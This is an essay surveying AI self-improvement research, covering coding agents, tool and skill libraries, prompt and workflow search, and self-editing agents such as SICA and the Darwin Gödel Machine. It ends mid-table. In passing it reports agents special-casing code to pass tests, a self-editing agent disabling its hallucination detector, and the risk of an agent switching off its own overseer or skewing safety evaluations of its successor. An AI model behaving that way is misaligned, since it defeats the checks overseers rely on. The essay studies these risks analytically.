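In SWE-bench, a model receives a real codebase and bug report and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's own software, which reduced one class of interface errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

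Autonomous debugging depends less on running code than the debugging loop suggests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 records of agents working on SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. They then gave three agents 200 of the tasks, with and without permission to run tests. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, forbidding tests lowered the success rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points. Claude Code also used less than half as many tokens when it couldn't run tests.

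This result is consistent with the 2023 work on self-review. A bug report is outside feedback, because someone has already noticed that the program is wrong and described how. The commercial agents needed only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, so there was often little for a test run to correct. The comparison is also imprecise. In a stricter trial on 100 tasks, Claude Code solved 63 when the software blocked its test commands and 67 when it could run tests freely.

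The commercial agents' failures are more worrying because in 81% to 100% of them, the agent's change passed the checks it ran but failed the official tests. Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days in leap years and fails a test for 2024. An agent could add a special rule for 2024, which would pass the test but leave the program wrong for 2028. If the agent writes the test itself, the test may reflect the agent's misunderstanding of the fault.

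Longer runs don't reliably help. *BeyondSWE* (2026), which tests agents on work beyond fixing bugs in a single codebase, found that results improved with more tokens at first, then levelled off or declined. In many of the longest runs, agents kept searching and attempting repairs without success.

The coding company Cognition designed a harder benchmark, FrontierCode, to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A change has to fix the fault without breaking anything else and follow the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it the following month, the best result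 in Anthropic's comparison. Leading agents can therefore pass the tests for most repairs in standard benchmarks, but their changes still often fall short of what a careful maintainer would accept.

### Faults in the code that trains models

Training code is hard to debug. Some faults stop the run with an error message, but others let it finish and produce a slightly worse model. These are hard to notice because nobody knows what score the correct code would have achieved. Checking a fix may also require another run on many expensive chips, whereas rerunning an ordinary program's tests usually takes minutes.

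On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model which it called "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the team used early versions to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and diagnose the results of tests and evaluations. Researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, find infrastructure faults and track patterns. Codex also proposed fixes and built applications for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of earlier ones.

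Engineers also used Codex to adapt and optimise the model's harness. When users ran into strange behaviour, staff used Codex to find bugs in how the harness assembled the model's context, and to trace why the system was reusing too little cached computation. Before the release, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching programs to count users' reactions, requests for clarification and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report.

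OpenAI's examples describe staff who used unfinished versions as tools while they worked on later ones, although "instrumental in creating itself" could suggest a model in charge of its own development. Finding a fault in the training infrastructure is a repair because it makes the run work as its designers intended. The work on the harness went further because it made a persistent change, but it isn't evidence of an improver gain.

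OpenAI says the help greatly accelerated its work but does not report how much time it saved. The new model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 64.0% for its predecessor. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. Neither increase shows the effect of debugging alone, because the release also drew on research projects that had taken months or years.

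Diagnosing evaluations is riskier than either, because an early version that wrongly blames a bad safety result on a broken test could weaken the check on its successor.

Anthropic describes one repair more precisely. A routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

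This is strong evidence of autonomous debugging, because the engineer supplied the problem and Claude found the method. The crashes also gave Claude clear outside feedback, since a job either fails or keeps running. A fault that lowered the finished model's quality without causing crashes would have been much harder to trace this way. Anthropic presents the incident as an example of its most open-ended tasks. Claude completed 76% of these successfully in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks can change from month to month.

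The repair restored a training process that had worked before the upgrade. It did not give Anthropic a better algorithm or better data, so the next model could arrive sooner without being more capable. Finding and fixing a hidden fault that had been degrading the weights, by contrast, would lead to a better model than the faulty process would have produced.

Saving researchers' time could still contribute to an improver gain if the improver is the whole company, including its staff and models. One incident that Anthropic selected cannot establish this. A fair test would give successive versions of Claude comparable faults and the same budget, then measure how much work it took to produce an equally large improvement in the next model. Debugging alone can at most eliminate the time lost to faults. If faults take up 20% of a project's time, removing all of them makes the project 1.25 times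 as fast, and any further speed-up has to come from better methods or more resources.

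## Using tools and making new ones

An agent that repairs a user's program normally keeps nothing from that work for its next job. If it writes a program for its own use and saves it, it can use that program again in later jobs. Tool making is therefore a more plausible step towards recursive self-improvement than debugging. But reports of AI "using tools" often fail to distinguish between calling a tool that someone else supplied, writing one for the current task, and keeping one for later tasks.

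### Calling a supplied tool

A tool call is text in a fixed format that gives a tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, as in the Codex loop.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 6.7 billion weights to call external tools in the middle of a sentence. In one example, the model was stating what share of 1,400 participants had passed a test. It wrote a call to a calculator, the software inserted the result, 0.29, and the model continued with "29%". It could also call a calendar, a translation system, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system.

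Nobody marked the places where a call would help. The model inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, software ran them, and a filter kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L measures how badly the model predicts the words that come next. L⁺ is L when the model sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two values of L without the result, one with the bare call and one with no call. The researchers set the threshold τ. A call therefore survived only if its result made the real text noticeably easier to predict. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls.

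On three tests of completing a statement with a missing fact, Toolformer beat the best model of its own size by 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. It called the question-answering system in 98.1% of cases, and that system was itself a language model trained to look up facts. Most of the added ability therefore came from a tool that people had built. Training changed Toolformer's weights, but the model could not add a sixth tool.

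### Writing a tool for the task at hand

An agent that can save files and run code can write a tool when none of the supplied ones fits. In an example from *CUAWright* (2026), an agent had to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that combined the images into a single picture and extracted the information from that, instead of opening them one at a time.

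Agents now routinely write their own tools. On OSWorld 2, a test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 84.8% of tasks. It wrote 776 programs and ran about a quarter of them more than once. Such a program saves work within the task, but it has a lasting effect on the agent only if the harness keeps it and makes it available in later tasks.

### Keeping tools in a library

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an expensive model, GPT-4, to make tools for a cheaper model to use. GPT-4 was given three solved examples of a task and wrote a general Python function for it. If the function crashed, GPT-4 tried again with the error message as input. It then wrote tests from three more examples and packaged the function with demonstrations of how to turn a question into a function call. For a meeting-scheduling task, for instance, GPT-4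 wrote a function that finds when several people are all free.

A third model, the dispatcher, checked each new request against the stored functions. The cheap model used a stored function if one fitted. Otherwise, the request went to a powerful model or a person, and the system saved such cases until it had enough examples to make a new tool. The researchers tested the tools on six kinds of task, with 240 problems each. GPT-3.5 performed about as well as GPT-4 when both used GPT-4's tools, and it cost much less.

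Keeping a tool pays off only if the agent uses it often enough. Suppose a tool costs F to make, and that each task costs s with the strong model alone and w with the cheap model and the tool. The tool saves money after n tasks if

n(s − w) > F

If an agent spends $1 making a tool that cuts the cost of a task from 5 cents to 1 cent, it has to use the tool on more than 25 tasks to save money.

Cai and colleagues were mainly concerned with the cost of repeated tasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the building game Minecraft, showed that an agent could acquire new skills in the form of programs. Chen and colleagues credit it with introducing the ever-growing skill library, in which an agent saves programs distilled from its experience and combines them into more complex ones. For example, a program for chopping wood could become one step in a program for building a shelter.

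A large library needs an index because the whole library won't fit in a prompt. Software can turn each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and use it to find related entries. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a library in which software also merges a new skill with an existing one if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The software deletes any skill that goes unselected for five rounds in a row, and an agent can promote especially useful skills to standing rules that appear in every prompt. This library starts empty with each new task, so it only helps with repeated attempts at the same task.

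### Whether self-made tools help on new tasks

The first careful checks of tool libraries were discouraging. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE, which saves functions as it solves problems, and LEGO-Prover, which saves small mathematical results for later proofs. Papers on both systems had reported better scores, but neither system directly reused the tools it had learned. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that LEGO-Prover's stored results were too specific to help with other problems. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) found that spending the same computation on repeated attempts can match or beat building a toolbox. Similarly, simple program repair often fails to beat spending the same computation on fresh attempts.

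More recent studies mostly test skills, which are folders of written instructions that may also contain programs. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 87 professional tasks with and without skills written by human experts. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had an agent write its own skills for a task without solving it, then gave only those skills to a fresh session.

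| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made every agent worse, though not always because of their content. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini, the agent never opened them. In a Claude Code run, writing the skills used up the session before the agent had produced an answer. Another self-written skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent ran the bundled conversion without question, so its answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's checker now accepts answers based on millimetres, but the run still shows how readily an agent trusts a stored assumption. The clearest success was a skill that listed the exact faults in the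 program to be fixed, so it would have been little use on other tasks.

In SkillsBench, the agent wrote each skill for the task it was about to face, so the benchmark doesn't test whether accumulating skills across tasks helps. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, had agents work through sequences of 100 related tasks in fields such as law and finance. In three fields, they compared three setups, using GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7. Agents that started every task afresh scored 0.469 out of 1 on average. Agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in view scored 0.585, and those that also maintained a skill library scored 0.582. The library added nothing on average, but it tended to help on tasks that demanded an exact answer and to hurt on open-ended questions.

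Some studies report better results for self-made skills. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that an agent's own skills beat human-written ones on the 47 of 75 tasks that the agent's skills covered. In *SkillCraft* (2026), saved combinations of tools usually ran without error when agents moved between easier and harder tasks of the same family. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) switched agents' stored experience on and off while keeping everything else the same. For GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, being able to reuse a saved procedure raised scores by 0.03 to 0.12, while being able to recall a saved fact raised them by 0.23 to 0.33. Together, these studies suggest that self-made tools can help on closely related tasks, but less, and less dependably, than good tools made by people.

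### From tool making to recursive self-improvement

The argument that tool making leads towards recursive self-improvement has three premises: tools extend what an agent can do, saved tools accumulate, and some tools help make new ones. If all three hold, an agent with a growing library of tools should keep getting better at improving itself.

The evidence for the first premise is strong when the tools are good, but heavy use of self-made tools can be a sign of weakness. In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 17 rounds to improve at each of 18 robot tasks by revising their own code, tools and notes. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 11. In later rounds, both generated over 96% of the robot's actions with tools they had written. GPT-6 Astra made almost no tools and solved 15 tasks. The researchers suggest that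 the Claude models used tools to make up for weaker perception and spatial reasoning.

The second premise is true of files but not necessarily of useful tools. *SkillZip* (2026) found that self-revised skills grew to about five times their original length in five rounds, as agents added overlapping rules and exceptions. In an experiment from *Selm* (2026), doubling a library from five skills to ten left accuracy at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added only two skills and marked down four. *SkillForge* (2026) describes skills that once helped but begin to interfere as the model improves, mostly because they impose a rigid procedure. A harmful entry in a shared library can also spread to every agent that uses the library, and Chen and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker's influence can persist this way after the attacker has lost access.

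Some evidence supports the third premise. In the robot experiments, agents built new tools by modifying earlier ones. When Opus 5.5 began a table-tidying task with files saved from other tasks, it first succeeded in round 7 instead of round 14. It combined a movement program from a packing task with a note about the best angle for grasping. Two other cases showed similar gains, but each was a single run, and the saved files included notes as well as tools.

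Even so, reaching a solution sooner doesn't show that the agent has become better at making tools, since it may just have more stored tools to use. A stored currency converter helps with questions about currency but doesn't make the next tool easier to build. A program that generates thorough tests for new tools could make every later tool easier to build or more reliable. That would be an improver gain even with the same weights, because the improver includes the tools it works with.

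A single improvement in how an agent makes tools would not compound by itself. Suppose an agent builds a test generator that cuts the time needed to make a reliable tool from ten hours to eight. Every later tool then takes eight hours, so the agent's library grows faster but at a steady rate. The gains would compound only if the agent used its tools to make a better test generator, then used that one to make an even better one.

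A direct test of whether a tool library helps an agent make better tools would give the agent the same unfamiliar tool-writing jobs and the same budget, once with its library and once without, then try the resulting tools on held-out tasks. Most existing studies score the agent's answers instead. Using a more capable model doesn't guarantee better tools. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models did not consistently write better skills. Developers can also train agents to make tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on 13 kinds of puzzle and holds back ten others to test whether the ability transfers. This training aims to make the agent better at making tools, whereas adding to a library may only give it more tools to use.

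### A profiler for model training

A profiler measures where a program spends its time. Suppose an agent writes one for a company's training code and finds that the chips spend 30% of each run waiting for data. Engineers halve the wait, so each run takes 85% as long and training is about 1.18 times as fast.

The profiler helps the engineers find the delay, but the speedup comes from their change to the training code. AlphaEvolve did the equivalent of both jobs when it found a faster version of a routine used to train Gemini. Writing one profiler has not made the agent better at writing another, so any gain in the ability to improve models belongs to the company as a whole, which now needs less chip time to improve its next model by the same amount. To credit the agent with that gain, we would also need to know whether the engineers could have found the delay just as quickly with an existing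 profiler.

Using the same profiler again would bring a smaller gain. Halving the remaining wait would make training only about 1.10 times as fast as it was after the first fix. The gains could continue if the faster training produced a more capable model that wrote a better profiler or found other kinds of savings.

The profiler could also do harm even if it had no errors. If it listed a safety test that runs during training among the largest delays, engineers in a hurry might run the test less often. The successor would then be finished sooner but with less safety testing.

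## Devising strategies and keeping them for later

A saved tool carries out one step of a job, but an agent also needs a method for deciding which steps to take and in what order. "Strategy synthesis" has no agreed technical meaning. Here it means a system working out its own method for a whole class of tasks.

A system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia synthesises a strategy if it learns from its failures that the second search should look for whatever the first one missed, and then works that way on later questions. If it only decides to look up a village and then the island the village is on, it has planned a single task. If it picks one of two search procedures supplied by engineers, it has chosen an existing method. A synthesised strategy may be a few instructions, a long playbook or code that orders the steps. All of these belong to the harness, so the weights stay the same.

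### Written lessons from failure

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early method that recorded what went wrong when an agent failed. The agent attempted a task, and an evaluator judged the result. After a failure, a model read the transcript and wrote a short lesson, which the harness added to the prompt for the next attempt. The harness usually kept only the last one to three lessons so the prompt stayed short.

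The researchers tried this on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The agent often acted for many steps as if it were holding an object that it had never picked up. A simple rule ended any attempt in which the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With written lessons, the agent solved 130 of the tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that only started again stopped improving after six or seven rounds. In a separate question-answering test, adding a written lesson to the agent's last transcript raised its score 8 percentage points above what it achieved with the transcript alone.

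Reflexion's lessons were meant for repeated attempts at the same task. For example, a note that the spatula isn't in the first drawer doesn't help in another kitchen. Reflexion improved the agent's next attempt more than its general ability, so it only partly fits the definition of strategy synthesis.

### Searching for better instructions

A system can look for a method that works on many tasks by writing several versions of its instructions and testing each on a range of examples. Promptbreeder, which Fernando and colleagues published in 2024, used a kind of evolution to do this. A model rewrote task prompts by following "mutation prompts", which could be instructions to simplify the wording or add a worked example. Liu and colleagues note that the mutation prompts evolved too, so Promptbreeder changed part of its own method for improving prompts.

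Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined this sort of search with written diagnosis. GEPA starts with a pool containing only the original instructions. It picks a version from the pool, runs it on three training tasks and records the steps, the scores and any explanation from the evaluator, such as a compiler error. A model reads this record and rewrites one of the system's prompts. If the new version does better on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and tests it on a larger validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average score on that set.

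To choose which version to rewrite, GEPA finds the best versions for each validation task, discards those that another version makes redundant, and picks at random from the rest, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. Later versions can then inherit what worked in a version that is mediocre overall but solves one hard problem. Always rewriting the version with the highest average can leave the search stuck refining one early idea. On four kinds of task, GEPA's method gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the leader.

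### From a failed search to a stored rule

One of GEPA's tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system searched once with the original question, summarised what it found and wrote a second query. Its starting instructions for writing that query were a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. After each attempt, the evaluator listed the relevant articles the system had not yet found.

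Suppose a model is asked for the population of the island group that contains a certain parish. Its first search finds an article on the parish, and the summary gives the parish's population. The model rewords the question, searches again and gets the same article. The model then receives feedback naming the article it needed, on the Madeira archipelago.

When the summary lacks a fact needed to answer the question, GEPA's final instructions tell the model to work out which related subject could supply it, rather than paraphrase the question. If the summary covers a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region, for example with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

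The rule also applies to questions that don't involve islands. When asked where an engineer's employer has its headquarters, the model can now search for the company after its first search finds the engineer's biography, instead of searching for the engineer again. The new instructions are only a page long, but they are a persistent change to the system, and they raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 38% to 69% on 300 test questions that were not used to develop them.

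### Playbooks that grow

Repeatedly rewriting a whole set of instructions can lose information they contain. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed a model maintaining a growing file of advice for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. At step 60, the file had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no advice.

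The ACE method stores advice in a playbook of separate numbered items and divides the work among three roles. A Generator attempts tasks and marks which items helped or misled it. A Reflector draws lessons from the attempts, and a Curator turns those lessons into a few new items. Ordinary code, not a model, then merges the new items into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so one bad rewrite can't wipe out the rest. People can also read the playbook and delete a harmful item, which is much harder with something a model has learned in its weights.

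The scores below are averages out of 100 on test tasks. Both methods had prepared their instructions on separate training tasks with known answers.

| Method | Model | Tasks | Original score | New score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Qwen3 8B | Six kinds, including contest mathematics and protecting private data | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 (reinforcement learning) |
| GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | The same six | 53.0 | 65.2 | 59.1 (TextGrad, another prompt optimiser) |
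| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 46.4 (GEPA) |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Two kinds, based on financial reports | 69.1 | 81.9 | 72.5 (GEPA) |

The six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini cost a modest $86 in total. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per kind of task, while reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning still scored higher on contest mathematics, at 38% to GEPA's 32%. On AppWorld, ACE needed 357 attempts and under three hours, while GEPA needed 1,434 attempts and 15 hours. Some of what these searches find also works for other models. Instructions that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points.

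The results depend heavily on feedback. ACE still reached 57.2 on AppWorld without the correct answers, because running code shows whether it worked. Labelling items in financial reports gives no such signal. When ACE updated its playbook during that test without the answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%; with the answers, it rose to 76.7%. The search also optimises for the score it is given, whether or not that score rewards anything worthwhile. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it favoured instructions that made a model fail. The resulting prompt contained stray facts about honey and dolphins and cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on contest mathematics from 76% to 10%.

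### Searching over whole workflows

Instructions specify how a model should do its part of a task, while a workflow determines how many times the system calls the model, what information each call receives and how the results are combined. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Hu, Lu and Clune published in 2025, a "meta-agent" reads an archive of earlier agent designs, writes a complete new one as code and adds what it discovers to the archive. One design might use three calls to solve a problem separately, a fourth to criticise the answers and a fifth to choose among them. The next design can reuse only the criticism step.

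*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a paper on self-improving coding agents, describes ADAS's designs as transferring across tasks and models. That would make them methods for a class of tasks rather than solutions to particular problems. However, ADAS's meta-agent designs other agents and does not change its own code.

A better score after such a search doesn't show that the search was worth the computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues in which automatic searches over harnesses did not consistently beat using the same computation to answer the questions. The resulting harnesses also generalised poorly to held-out tasks. As with saved tools, frequent reuse can justify the computation used in the search.

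### Revising the way of improving

GEPA, ACE and ADAS improve a method for doing tasks, but people design the improvement procedure. An agent that could revise this procedure would be closer to recursive self-improvement. Agents seem to rarely make even smaller changes of this sort. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined coding agents that trained other models. According to Turing Post, the agents completed 5,111 training runs and raised the models' average score from 10.4% to 23.0%, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases. They usually chose an approach at the start and then adjusted its details.

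An agent given a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent to diagnose results closed 75.1% of the gap to a professionally trained version of the model, up from 48.6%. It got better at carrying out its plan but was no more willing to abandon it. When people made suggestions, an agent started with a different plan but then went back to making small adjustments.

Metaⁿ, which Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang introduced in August 2026, adds new layers of strategy on top of an existing system. Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026) describes a fixed operation, Ω, that the system applies repeatedly to its own products. Let Sₖ be the system with *k* added layers and Tₖ the records of its attempts. The next layer is then

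Lₖ₊₁ = Ω(Sₖ, Tₖ)

Each layer in Metaⁿ contains strategic guidance, which the system works through before it attempts a problem, and a set of helper programs. The third layer, for example, draws on the code of the first two and on the failures that remained after both were added. Metaⁿ stops adding layers when they no longer raise the validation score.

Metaⁿ beat earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed not to be solvable with memorised skills, Metaⁿ was the only method tested that scored above zero. Its layers also took on different roles, such as sorting tasks or maintaining algorithms, without being told to. Most of the gain from recursion came from the information each layer passed to the next.

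This is good evidence that a system can build strategies on top of strategies, but weak evidence that it gets better at improving, because Ω never changes. One could count the accumulated layers as part of the improver, since they shape what Ω writes next. Researchers would then have to test Ω on an unfamiliar system with and without those layers, as they would with a tool library.

Other work does change the improvement procedure. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) evolves the method an agent uses to build its playbook, and reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts. That result compares two different methods rather than earlier and later versions of one improver. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), an agent runs its own campaign to improve another agent's harness and learns from the outcome how to run the next one. FreeEvolve matched or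 beat procedures designed by people in four environments. The agent carried forward a way of running campaigns rather than knowledge of any one subject.

The most direct test comes from *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026). Starting from the same system with the same budget, a revised improver raised the average score by 7.2 points, while the original improver raised it by 4.9. This is an improver gain, although Liu and colleagues note that the budget does not count the resources used to revise the improver. The gains shrank in later rounds. By the fifth, the version with revisions was adding 1.4 points and the one without was adding 0.7. *MetaRSI / RSI2* attributes the decline mainly to the benchmark having fewer points left to gain as scores rise. A harder benchmark might therefore keep the improvement going for longer, but these results show no acceleration.

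### New strategies and retrieved ones

A sceptic can object that these systems only recombine methods already in their training data. GEPA's rule about searching for the missing fact is advice any librarian might give, and ADAS can build its workflows from familiar steps such as criticism and voting. On this view, the search finds human knowledge that suits the task, and progress will stop when the useful combinations run out.

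Information theory supports part of the objection. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, discuss a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If Y is data about some part of the world X, and a system computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that only reworks its training data therefore cannot learn more about the world than the data contain. Zenil and colleagues also warn that if one family of models both proposes changes and judges them, a rising score may mean only that the models increasingly agree with themselves.

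The theorem still leaves room for improvement. A failed test or a list of missing articles is new information from outside the model, so the limit no longer depends on the training data alone. Even without new information, a search can make existing information usable, as Zenil and colleagues accept. A telephone directory sorted by name contains the owner of every number, but finding the owner of a particular number could take days. Sorting the directory by number adds no facts but cuts the lookup to seconds.

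A strategy does not have to be new to be useful and lasting. The rule about missing facts nearly doubled a model's score on questions it had not seen, and it would have done so even if it had come from an existing handbook. An old method counts as an improver gain if it lets the system make its next improvement with fewer resources. Originality matters more for how far the process can go, because a system limited to a fixed stock of methods would eventually use up the best ones, while one that invents methods might not.

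A good score on unfamiliar problems is not enough to show that a strategy is new, because old methods can solve new puzzles. Researchers could test for this by asking the original model for a thousand strategies without feedback. If the winning strategy is among them, the search selected it and did not invent it. If it isn't, they could look for it in the training data, at least for models such as K2-Horizon whose developers have published the data. They could easily miss a paraphrase, so failing to find the strategy would not prove that it was new.

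Tasks that postdate the training data give better evidence, if the experiment controls what else the system can read. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to help GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. Without GEPA, the programs used about 4% of the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic on average, even after repeated corrections. With GEPA they used 31%, and a single stored prompt reached 27%. But GEPA looked up passages from technical manuals whenever a program failed, so the prompt could contain methods that were new to the model but already known to the chip's engineers. A stronger test would use an environment invented for the purpose, with no manual and no feedback except the results of the system's own actions. If the system's strategy then beat experts' best methods on held-out tasks, and nobody could trace it to an earlier source, retrieval would be a poor explanation.

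## Agents that rewrite their own code

A harness is software, so a coding agent can edit its own harness just as it edits a user's program. The edits affect every later task, including the agent's next attempt to edit itself. This is as close as working systems have come to the provable Gödel machine.

### The rewriting loop

Most of these systems follow the same steps and leave the model's weights unchanged. Software copies the harness into a sandbox. An agent reads the code and the results of earlier versions, then writes an edit, such as a new tool or a rule for retrying after a failure. The edited copy attempts a set of test tasks. The system keeps or discards the copy depending on the result, then starts again from one of the versions it has kept.

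An early example is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman, Lorch, Mackey and Kalai published in 2024. STOP begins with a short program called the improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts a model for better versions and returns the best one. Because the improver is also a program, STOP can run the improver on its own code. A rewritten improver scores well if the programs it works on get better.

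STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles rather than real codebases. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, STOP's rewritten improver beat the original when the model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Self-editing apparently needs a model that is already fairly capable.

### Keeping the best version so far

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the loop to an agent that could do ordinary software work. Their agent, SICA, started with a few basic tools and could edit all of its own code. In each round, the best version so far read the records of earlier versions, chose an improvement and wrote it. The researchers rated each version with a formula that also rewarded low cost and speed:

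U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − c/10) + 0.25(1 − t/300)

Here p is the test score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem in dollars (capped at 10) and t is the time in seconds (capped at 300). A version that cost a dollar less per problem therefore gained as much as one that scored five percentage points higher. An attempt that ran out of time earned half of U.

Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14. The rise was not steady, and the rate fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13. The run cost about $7,000. Some of the agent's edits to its own code were clearly useful. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote tools for changing selected lines. It later wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a given name.

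SICA answered the same 50 questions in every round, and its scores helped determine which version to build on. The 53% therefore partly reflects choosing the highest of several noisy scores, and SICA might score lower on other questions. Its gains also depended on the task. It improved from 65% to 71% on programming contest questions but barely improved on tests of mathematics and science. One of the models inside SICA, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on those two tests by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning steps SICA added interfered with a model already trained to reason.

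SICA also had an overseer, a second model that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task, and could stop it. SICA could edit the overseer's code. Nothing suggests that SICA weakened the overseer, but a more capable agent with the same access could switch off its own supervision.

### Keeping an archive

SICA always builds on its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, instead keeps an archive of agents and, like GEPA, can return to a mediocre one. Its successor chooses which agent to edit in a similar way, described by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

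w = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m)))

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of working versions already made from that agent. Suppose the top three agents score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, so m is 0.45. If the loop has already made nine working versions from the leader and none from the third agent, the weights of those two agents are about 0.06 and 0.38. The loop is then about six times as likely to edit the third agent, because it has hardly explored changes to that agent.

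The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about two thirds as large.

In the DGM, the agent that takes the coding tests also edits its own code, so getting better at coding may also make it better at editing itself. This wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems wouldn't make it better at editing code. A fixed procedure that people wrote makes the important decision of what the agent should improve, based on the test results and the agent's code.

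The DGM also raised an agent's score without making the intended improvement. When the researchers tried to stop the agent from hallucinating, one version disabled the code that detected hallucinations but kept hallucinating.

### Making the improver editable

Hyperagents remove the DGM's fixed instruction procedure. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The first meta agent is told only to modify any part of the codebase. Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules that train a simulated robot. They ran each method five times and report median scores on held-out tests.

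| Method | Predicting paper decisions | Writing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
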